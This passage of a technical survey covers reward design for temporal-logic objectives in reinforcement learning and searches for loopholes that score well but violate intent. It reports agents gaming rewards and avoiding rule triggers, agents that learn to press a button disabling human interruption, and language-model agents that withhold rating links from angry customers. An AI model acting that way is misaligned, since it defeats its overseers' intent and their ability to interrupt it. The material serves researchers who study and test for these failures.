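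CyclER first lists every path through the automaton that leads from the start to an accepting state, or from one accepting state to the next, without going round a smaller loop on the way. It then scores a recorded run as follows:

1. Each transition on a path of length n earns 1/n.
2. A transition earns this only once until the next accepting visit, after which all transitions can earn again.
3. At every accepting visit, and at the end of the run, the software adds up the rewards for each path since the last accepting visit and keeps the path with the highest total.

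Suppose the agent has reached red and then green when the run ends. On the path "red, then green, then yellow", it has completed two of three transitions and earns 2/3. On the path "red, then green and yellow together", it has completed one of two and would earn 1/2. CyclER uses the first path. The designer doesn't have to know in advance which paths are physically possible, for example whether the green and yellow regions overlap.

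Giving the reward only once prevents the parcel loop. *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes an automaton in which an accepting cycle shares a transition with a cycle that never reaches an accepting state. If that transition gave a reward every time, the agent could collect unlimited reward by repeating the non-accepting cycle.

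Unlike potential-based shaping, CyclER does not take partial credit back. An agent that gets stuck after red and green keeps its 2/3. Completing rounds forever returns about 100 if each accepting visit discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99, so a guaranteed 2/3 beats only a plan with less than about a 0.7% chance of success. Shah and colleagues prove that CyclER remains approximately optimal for satisfying the formula, under assumptions similar to those for eventual discounting.

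They tested it in Flat World and two other simulated environments with continuous movement. In Zones, a robot travels between four coloured areas, and in Buttons, it presses two buttons repeatedly while avoiding moving obstacles. Each environment also had ordinary rewards unrelated to the formula, such as bonus regions or penalties for hazards. They mainly compared it with LCER, an experience-reuse technique by Voloshin and colleagues that rewards only accepting visits. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run.

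| Reward for the formula | Flat World | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER, with the ordinary rewards removed | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness (TLTL) | Not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robustness (BHNR) | Not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Flat World, the LCER agent ignored the formula and averaged 103 in ordinary rewards, compared with 45 for the CyclER agent. Removing the ordinary rewards only partly solved the problem, which suggests that both distraction by those rewards and sparse feedback contributed to it.

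The results come from the best policies found during training, and two accepting visits in a finite run cannot show that an agent would keep making them forever. CyclER still needs a suitable weight for the formula. In Flat World, a weight of 100 produced no accepting visits and 63 in ordinary rewards, while a weight of 300 produced 2.0 accepting visits and 37 in ordinary rewards.

### Scoring how strongly a formula holds

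The last two rows of the table use *robustness*, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Li and colleagues, who introduced the TLTL reward, compute robustness from measurements such as distances. The condition s < 10 has robustness 10 − s at each step. "Eventually" takes the maximum robustness over the run and "always" takes the minimum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

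In their example, s is 11 at the first step and 5 at the second, so the scores for s < 10 are −1 and 5. F(s < 10) has a robustness of 5 because the condition holds at some step with a margin of 5. G(s < 10) has a robustness of −1 because the condition fails at the first step by a margin of 1.

Robustness distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it also rewards satisfying the formula by a wider margin. A policy that always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.5 has an average robustness of 0.5. A policy that satisfies it 60% of the time with a margin of 5, and otherwise misses by 1, averages 2.6. A learner that maximises average robustness therefore chooses the second policy, which fails 40% of the time.

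Li and colleagues calculate robustness once, at the end of a run, because it depends on the whole trajectory. In their simulated tasks, that meant one value per run of 200 or 500 steps. A designer who wants more frequent feedback might add up the scores of the individual steps instead, but this changes the objective. The change is visible in two four-step runs for each of these rules: "always stay more than 1 metre from the vase" and "eventually come within 2 metres of the office".

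| Rule and run | Distances in metres | Scores | Robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase: keeps a modest distance | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (satisfied) | 4 |
| Vase: stays far away, then hits it | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 5, −1 | −1 (violated) | 14 |
| Office: goes round to the entrance | 8, 8, 8, 0 | −6, −6, −6, 2 | 2 (satisfied) | −16 |
| Office: waits outside a window | 3, 3, 3, 3 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 (violated) | −4 |

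For both rules, the run that breaks the rule has the higher sum. Adding up the scores turns "always" and "eventually" into an average, so a robot can make up for hitting the vase by staying far from it beforehand. In the office task, the robot earns more by staying fairly close to the office than by taking the detour that leads inside.

Using the correct minimum and maximum can also give unhelpful feedback. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a 10-metre square and must visit a zone of radius 1 metre at each corner. Every zone's centre is 7.07 metres away, so each visit starts with a score of −6.07, and "and" takes the lowest of the four scores. If the robot visits three corners but never gets closer to the fourth, it scores −6.07, the same as if it had not moved.

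This may help explain the zeros in the table. The agents trained on the two robustness rewards improved their own scores, but Shah and colleagues found that this did not correspond to completing the task. They argue that robustness on a finite run is often a poor guide for endless tasks and for goals that the agent may visit in any order. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER itself used robustness, but only for the next transition on a path, and it rewarded the change in the score from one step to the next. Moving towards a button adds reward and moving away subtracts the same amount, so pacing back and forth yields no net reward.

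### When the detector is wrong

All these methods assume that the labels are correct, so a false report of coffee counts the same as real coffee. This is a gap between the propositions and the designer's intent, and an agent can gain reward from it without tampering with the detector.

Suppose a detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office after a report of coffee. With γ = 0.99, a robot that fetches real coffee and delivers it in 80 moves has a return of 0.99⁷⁹, or about 0.45. A robot that waits beside the office for a false report and then steps inside has an expected return of about 0.50. Waiting gives a higher expected return whenever the real trip takes more than 70 moves.

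Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what agents do with unreliable labels. (They are a different team from the one behind the TLTL reward.) One of their tasks is a small mining grid in which a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite and has only an estimate, for each cell, of the probability that the cell contains gold. They compared three ways of keeping track of the reward machine's state:

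- *Naive* treats the detector's best guess as fact.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every report as new evidence.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* predicts the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that some reports are linked.

Treating linked reports as independent makes an agent overconfident. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there twice does not improve the odds, because the cell contains either gold or pyrite. But independent updating raises the estimate to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and to 0.97 after ten. Agents that updated this way dug repeatedly in the same cell. Naive agents often dug up pyrite at a cell with an estimated 0.6 chance of gold and went straight to the depot. Agents that modelled temporal dependencies dug in several different cells, which does improve the chance of finding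 gold.

Similar behaviour appeared in two larger simulations. In a kitchen-cleaning task, agents with independent updating often stayed in the foyer. There was a small chance that each chore was already done, and the method counted that chance again at every step until the estimated probability that the kitchen was clean was nearly 1. In a driving task where agents had only a forward-facing camera, naive agents often reversed through a red light without seeing its colour.

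Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments, averaged over eight runs. But it needs training data that includes the true machine states, which may be hard to get for rare events.

Li and colleagues calculated the training rewards from the true labels, so these agents collected no false rewards. Digging ten times in a pyrite cell, for example, earned nothing. The errors affected only the agent's belief about its progress, which makes this a learning gap. The experiments show that agents act on false progress, but they don't show how strongly agents would pursue it if it also earned rewards.

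Parac and colleagues come closer to that case, because their reward depends on the detector. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine itself from noisy traces. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced an earlier version of the method. At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. These rewards telescope too, so the agent cannot collect unlimited reward by repeating a doubtful event.

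False reports can still build up. In one worked example, the detector is right 99% of the time and coffee is available in 2 of 108 cells. Because coffee is rare, a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time. On bare floor, each step raises the agent's belief that it has coffee by an average of up to 0.67 percentage points. After 100 such steps, that belief averages about 49% if the errors are independent.

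Parac and colleagues saw this effect when they made all three relevant sensors noisy. With a hand-written machine that described the task correctly, the belief in success could grow until it ended the episode early. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, and agents using it did better than agents using the hand-written one. Parac and colleagues treat the early endings as an obstacle to learning and do not report whether any agent sought out false reports.

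In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were noisy, with a confidence of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels worked well on three office tasks without noise, but it did worse with noise and no longer converged on the hardest task. Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at 1.0 and 0.9, and at 0.8 it struggled only on the hardest. With the same 0.8 confidence, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance fell at four and collapsed at five because error-free examples became too rare. Prob-IRM assumes that someone, such as a human supervisor, reliably reports when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

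A designer can make false rewards rarer by requiring two reports in a row before the machine advances. If errors are independent, this reduces a false-report rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It doesn't help with the pyrite cell, where a second report repeats the first mistake, so the designer needs a different kind of evidence there, such as an assay at the depot.

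## Which loopholes adversarial search finds

An engineer can look for these loopholes before deployment by searching for behaviour that scores well but violates the intent. An exact search method is reliable if it always finds such behaviour when the model contains any. If the method involves chance, its reliability can be measured by how often it succeeds in independent runs. For example, ten successes in ten runs support a true success rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence.

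Repeated runs can make up for a low success rate if it is not zero. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a loophole, 14 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. But more runs do not help if the searcher can never reach the loophole, and until the first success, the engineer cannot tell whether the success rate is low or zero.

### Three ways to search

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What the search returns | What an empty result means |
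|---|---|---|---|
| Exact analysis | A finite model of the environment, an automaton or reward machine, and a description of the unwanted behaviour | A run or policy with that behaviour | The model contains no such behaviour |
| Training a learner | A simulator and the objective | A policy | This learner did not find it |
| Falsification | A simulated system, a formula with time limits, and the permitted inputs | An input that makes the system violate the formula | This search did not find one within its budget |

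Exact analysis works on the product of the environment and the automaton. For the coffee robot, this product has 324 states, and software can check them all in an instant. But the number grows quickly as the environment becomes more detailed. Adding ten doors that can each be open or shut multiplies it by 1,024, to 331,776.

Falsification tools run a simulation, compute the robustness of the resulting trace, and change the inputs to push the robustness below zero. They look for runs that violate a formula, whereas a run that exploits an intent gap satisfies it. An engineer can still use them by writing the intended behaviour as a second formula. If the author of the FrozenLake task wants the agent to visit "act", the tool can search for a violation of

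task formula → F act,

which is a run that satisfies the task formula without visiting "act". The search then has to control the agent's moves. Falsifiers usually vary only the inputs from outside, such as a driver's use of the pedals, and that tests one finished controller instead of the objective.

### What counts as a witness

A *witness* is evidence that proves a loophole is present. A single recorded run is enough for some patterns, while others need a model of the environment.

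**Trigger avoidance.** Once the author has stated that the trigger should occur, one finite trace is enough to prove that the objective permits avoidance. To show that a particular policy tends to avoid the trigger, the engineer needs many runs and a rate, such as the vacuity score.

**The end of the episode.** A finite trace can also reveal this loophole when compared with a statement of the intended behaviour. In its trace, the idle patrol robot doesn't visit the gate before step 100, which is wrong if the author wanted regular visits. Running the same policy for 200 steps gives further evidence if the policy doesn't depend on a clock that stops at 100.

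To demonstrate **endless deferral**, a search must find a loop that makes no progress and that the policy never leaves. A recording cannot show that the policy never leaves. A robot with a 0.3% chance of leaving at each step would still wait for 1,000 steps in a row about 5% of the time, yet it would eventually leave with probability 1. With a known model, software can search the transitions that the policy uses for a region with no exit and no accepting state.

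To show that a learner can break an assumption about the environment, the search must find a situation from which the environment can no longer satisfy that assumption, and a policy that brings the situation about. For example, a robot might park in front of a door that the environment is assumed to open. A trace in which the door stays shut isn't enough, since the door might have stayed shut whatever the robot did.

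**Reward gaps.** An engineer needs two policies to show a reward gap, not just a single run, because the fault lies in how the reward ranks policies. The engineer compares each policy's return and its probability of satisfying the specification. In the example by Voloshin and colleagues, the gamble has the higher return but the lower satisfaction probability. The same comparison reveals the fault when a robot keeps picking up its parcel instead of delivering it.

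A run demonstrates a **false-label** loophole when its labels differ from what happened. Software that reads only the labels cannot find such a run, so the engineer needs a model of the detector or an independent record, such as video of the coffee machine.

### What exact methods catch

Exact methods have the best record of finding gaps between a formula and its intent. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes Beer and colleagues' experience that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. On broken assumptions, the synthesis tool Conner and colleagues used produced a controller with a trap in all 44 trials of one specification.

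Some checks need only the formula. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* applied three such checks to 87 specifications that people with and without experience of system requirements had written from English descriptions of car behaviour. Five were either impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that had no effect.

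In one task, the speed had to go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote, in effect, F(fast → G fast), with time limits on both operators. Every run satisfies this formula. If the car is ever slow during the 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, and if it is never slow, the car has stayed fast from the start. The checker reported the problem in 7 seconds, but took 11 hours on another formula.

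The remaining 68 specifications passed all three checks, but they may still be wrong. For example, "always below 120" passes even if the author meant 160.

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, added a set of automatic checks to slugs, the GR(1) synthesis tool. One check removes each assumption in turn and tests whether a controller still exists. If it does, the assumption is unnecessary, which may mean that the engineer wrote a guarantee badly and had expected it to need that assumption. A script runs all the checks and writes a report.

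Another loophole comes from the way software stores numbers. Suppose the environment chooses a and the system chooses b, both from 0 to 7, and the system must keep a + b below 7. If the environment chooses 7, no choice of b works. But if the software stores the sum in three bits, the sum wraps round after 7, so 7 + 1 becomes 0 and the system can meet the requirement by choosing 1. An exact solver will use this trick if it is the only way to win, because it works on the encoded formula.

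Ehlers and Raman acknowledge that their checks cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for. Every exact method has this limit, because its guarantee covers only the model and the description of unwanted behaviour that someone supplies.

### When a learner finds nothing

Training a learner on the objective seems the most realistic test, since that is how the loophole would arise in practice. But the learner may fail at the task altogether, as several clear cases in Bacchiani's audit show.

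In SGW9, a published task on a 9-by-9 grid, the agent must visit coloured cells in a set order without hitting a wall. The formula also requires it to stop touching bombs after three contacts in a row. SGW15 has a larger grid and a moving enemy. The other three tasks come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that DeepMind designed to expose specification failures.

| Task | Ordinary task reward | Sparse acceptance reward | Distance shaping |
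|---|---|---|---|
| SGW9 | 0 of 28 seeds found a satisfying policy | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| SGW15 | 0 of 11 seeds found a satisfying policy | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | Satisfaction probability 0.5 in all 50 seeds | 0.5 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | 0 in 47 of 50 seeds | 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 |
| Whisky and Gold | 1 in 27 of 50 seeds | 1 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |

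The largest checks on the two SGW tasks ran for 2 million episodes with the sparse reward and 1 million with the ordinary reward. Shaping needed at most 3,000 episodes. The two formula-based rewards have the same optimal policies, so shaping only made those policies easier to find.

Suppose an engineer had used the sparse reward to test the SGW9 formula for loopholes. Any policy that exploits an intent gap satisfies the formula, so a learner that found no satisfying policy in 28 runs could not have found an exploit. The lack of exploits would have reflected a weak search and given the engineer no evidence that the objective was safe. If the engineer then switched to the shaped reward to make the agent useful, the agent would reach satisfying policies for the first time, and some of them might be exploits.

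Zero successes in 28 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that this learner succeeds less than about 10% of the time with this reward and budget. This bound doesn't fix the test, because it doesn't apply to other learners.

The results for Absent Supervisor and Safe Interruptibility show why an engineer also needs to know the best achievable value. In Absent Supervisor, the agent must reach a goal and avoid punishment when nobody is watching. With the sparse reward, the satisfaction probability stopped at 0.5, although 1 was possible. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent must reach the goal without pressing a button that disables a human's ability to interrupt it. The maximum there is 0.5 because an interruption may stop the agent on the way. Without the exact optimum for each task, the two results would look equally good.

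In Safe Interruptibility, the learner also reliably finds a conflict between reward and formula. The ordinary task reward favours pressing the button, and agents trained on it pressed it in 47 of 50 seeds. Whisky and Gold is a milder case. The policy that maximises the ordinary reward there is already safe, and a larger training budget was enough for agents to learn it.

No single reward is best for every search. Shaping was far better at solving the SGW tasks, but on FrozenLake the sparse reward led more agents to avoid the trigger. An engineer who wants to know whether a loophole exists can train an agent directly on the unwanted behaviour. Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiment with a formula that forbade "act" works as such a test. It shows that the loophole is reachable, but not how often an agent trained on the original formula would use it.

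### When the trigger never fires

The loophole that lets learners satisfy a rule by avoiding its trigger also makes violations harder for falsification tools to find. To violate "if a request arrives, a grant must follow", a search must first produce a request. Runs without one provide no information about the response.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* used the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to measure how often the trigger occurred in a simulated car with automatic transmission. The table shows the results.

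| Requirement in English | Simulations | Simulations in which the trigger occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No change from gear 2 to gear 1 and back within 2.5 seconds | 2,000 | 11 |
| After a change into gear 1, no other gear for 2.5 seconds | 2,000 | 6 |
| If the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm, the speed does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | 307 | 210 |
| Within 10 seconds the speed is above 80, and from then on the engine stays below 4,500 rpm | 2,000 | 4 |

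For three of the four requirements, more than 99% of the simulations did not test the response, so counting simulations would badly overstate how thoroughly the search tested the car.

The last row hides an intent gap as well. The English says that the car reaches 80 "and" then keeps its engine speed down, but the published formula has an implication in place of "and":

F(speed ≥ 80 → G(engine ≤ 4,500)), with time limits on both operators.

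A car satisfies the formula if it is slower than 80 at even one moment in the first 10 seconds. In 1,996 simulations the car never reached 80 in that time, so it passed the formula but failed the English requirement. The falsifier was searching for violations of the formula, so it did not report these runs. The vacuity check flags them. Checking the formula alone could miss the mistake, because the formula can still be violated by a car that stays above 80 throughout with its engine racing.

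Robustness often gives the search little help in reaching a trigger. For the rule "if the speed is above 80, the engine must stay below 4,500 rpm", the robustness at any moment is the larger of two margins, 80 minus the speed and 4,500 minus the engine speed. At a speed of 30 and 1,500 rpm, the margins are 50 and 3,000, so the robustness is 3,000. Accelerating to 75 at the same engine speed shrinks the first margin to 5, but the robustness is still 3,000, so it does not reflect how close the speed now is to the trigger. A gear change is even harder to approach because it either happens or does not, so there is no margin to shrink.

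In *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications*, Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017) used the vacuity check in falsifying such formulas. A simple way to apply the idea is to search first for any input that makes the trigger occur, then vary that input to look for a missing response. If the trigger occurs in 6 of 2,000 simulations, finding it takes about 333 simulations on average, and later simulations can focus on what happens after the trigger.

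### Recent falsification results

The gear 1 requirement is still used as a benchmark, with slightly different time limits. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual competition between falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each formula, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

The competition has two rules for inputs. Under one, participants choose the shape of the throttle and brake signals. Under the other, the signals must stay constant for a set time and then jump. The table shows how many of the ten attempts violated the gear 1 rule.

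| Searcher | Shape chosen by participants | Constant with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 10 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 |
| ATheNA | 5 | 10 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, successor to S-TaLiRo, with either of two algorithms | 0 | 10 |

When the throttle and brake inputs could jump, random search needed only about 20 simulations on average to find a violation, probably because sudden changes make the car change gear. So the requirement can look almost impossible or very easy to violate, depending on which inputs the engineer allows. ATheNA's five successes with freely shaped inputs relied on a hand-written score that steered the throttle towards particular settings. Its developers gave the automatic robustness score no weight for this formula.

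Even a statistical estimate can mislead. Part-X, one of Ψ-TaLiRo's algorithms, divides the input space and estimates what share of it leads to a violation. One benchmark formula, a version of "again and again" with deadlines, concerns a line of five cars. For every moment in the first 65 seconds, there must be a 5-second stretch, starting within the next 30 seconds, when the gap between the last two cars stays at least 8. Part-X found no violation in ten attempts with the prescribed inputs, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval for the violating share was zero. Two other tools, ForeSee and CRLFal, each found violations in eight of ten attempts.

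Violations can exist even when the violating share rounds to zero. On the matching rule for gear 2, for example, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts and again reported an upper limit of zero. Khandait and colleagues present these estimates without analysing them in depth.

CRLFal is a reinforcement learner trained to violate the formula. Its reward at every step depends on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. With at most 100 simulations per attempt, it broke a simple speed limit in all ten attempts, while random search failed in all ten with 1,500. As with Bacchiani's shaped reward, feedback along the way made the difference between finding the behaviour and missing it, although the two search methods also differ in other respects.

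The organisers replay each reported input through an independent checker where they can. This can catch cases where a tool's score for a run disagrees with the formula. FalCAuN, for example, reads signals only at fixed intervals, and the checker could not confirm some of its violations. A learner's supposed exploit needs the same check, using the true labels where possible.

All these formulas have time limits, so the competition says nothing about endless deferral or other properties that no finite run can decide.

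### Language models as searchers

One competitor, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. It gives GPT-5 the formula, the permitted inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts, then simulates the proposals. On the speed limit that random search never broke, the first proposal succeeded in all ten runs, though full throttle with no braking is an obvious guess from the formula.

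GLLMPro did not outperform random search on every formula. On one rule with an implication about the gaps between cars, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten attempts and random search in all ten. On the gear 1 rule with jumps, both always succeeded, but GLLMPro needed about 36 simulations on average and random search about 20. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort in these tests, so newer models may do better.

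GLLMPro attacks a fixed system on an engineer's behalf, but a language model may also exploit its own objective. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested for this in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. None uses a temporal formula or a reward machine, but one closely resembles trigger avoidance. In that setting, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can avoid bad ratings by not sending the link to angry customers.

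The test measures how much more often the agent leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a satisfied one, which separates avoidance from forgetfulness. A similar comparison would work for a formula, using one version of the task in which the trigger lowers the agent's reward and another in which it doesn't.

All the frontier models in the study exploited their instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often. Telling models not to exploit the setting reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. These results make it more plausible that capable language-model agents would find loopholes in formal objectives, but they don't measure how often any of the patterns described here occurs.

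### The record by pattern

For most patterns, no one has systematically measured how often learners find the loophole. None of these studies counts how often trained agents force an assumption to fail, postpone an "eventually" goal forever, end an episode to escape a duty, or seek out false labels for reward.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and note that researchers seldom document such cases formally. Such a collection can show that learners sometimes find loopholes but not how often, because it leaves out the training runs in which nothing surprising happened.

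In the table, "proof" means that a mathematical argument or an exact solver has shown that the loophole exists, whether or not anyone has seen a learner use it.

| Pattern | Gap | Witness | Exact check | Learners' record | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a trigger | Intent | A trace that satisfies the formula without a trigger the author wanted | Strengthen the clause and compute the vacuity score | 44 of 50 FrozenLake agents with sparse reward; all 15 Taxi agents | Proof; repeated measurements on small grids, from one preprint |
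| Breaking an assumption | Intent | A policy that leaves the environment unable to comply | Well-separation test, then inspection of the controller | No rate measured | Proof and many synthesis cases; only inference for learners |
| Preferring a gamble under discounting | Reward | Two policies that return and satisfaction probability rank in opposite orders | Compute both values for the return-maximising policy | No rate measured for ordinary discounting | Proof; few direct experiments |
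| Postponing a goal forever | Learning | A loop without progress that the policy never leaves | Search the policy's transitions for closed regions without accepting states | No rate measured | Proof in small examples; no finite test can confirm it |
| Using the end of the episode | Intent or reward | A finite trace and a statement of the intended behaviour | Compare the formula's finite and infinite meanings | Anecdotes without rates | Proof for the formulas; weak for learners |
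| Repeating a rewarded stage | Reward | A cycle with a higher return than finishing | Compute the return-maximising policy and its satisfaction probability | No rate measured for reward machines | Proof by arithmetic; indirect experiments |
| Acting on false labels | Intent or learning | A run whose labels differ from the real events | Add the detector's errors to the model | Agents acted on false progress; no rate for seeking false rewards | Moderate for mistaken beliefs; weak for deliberate exploitation |
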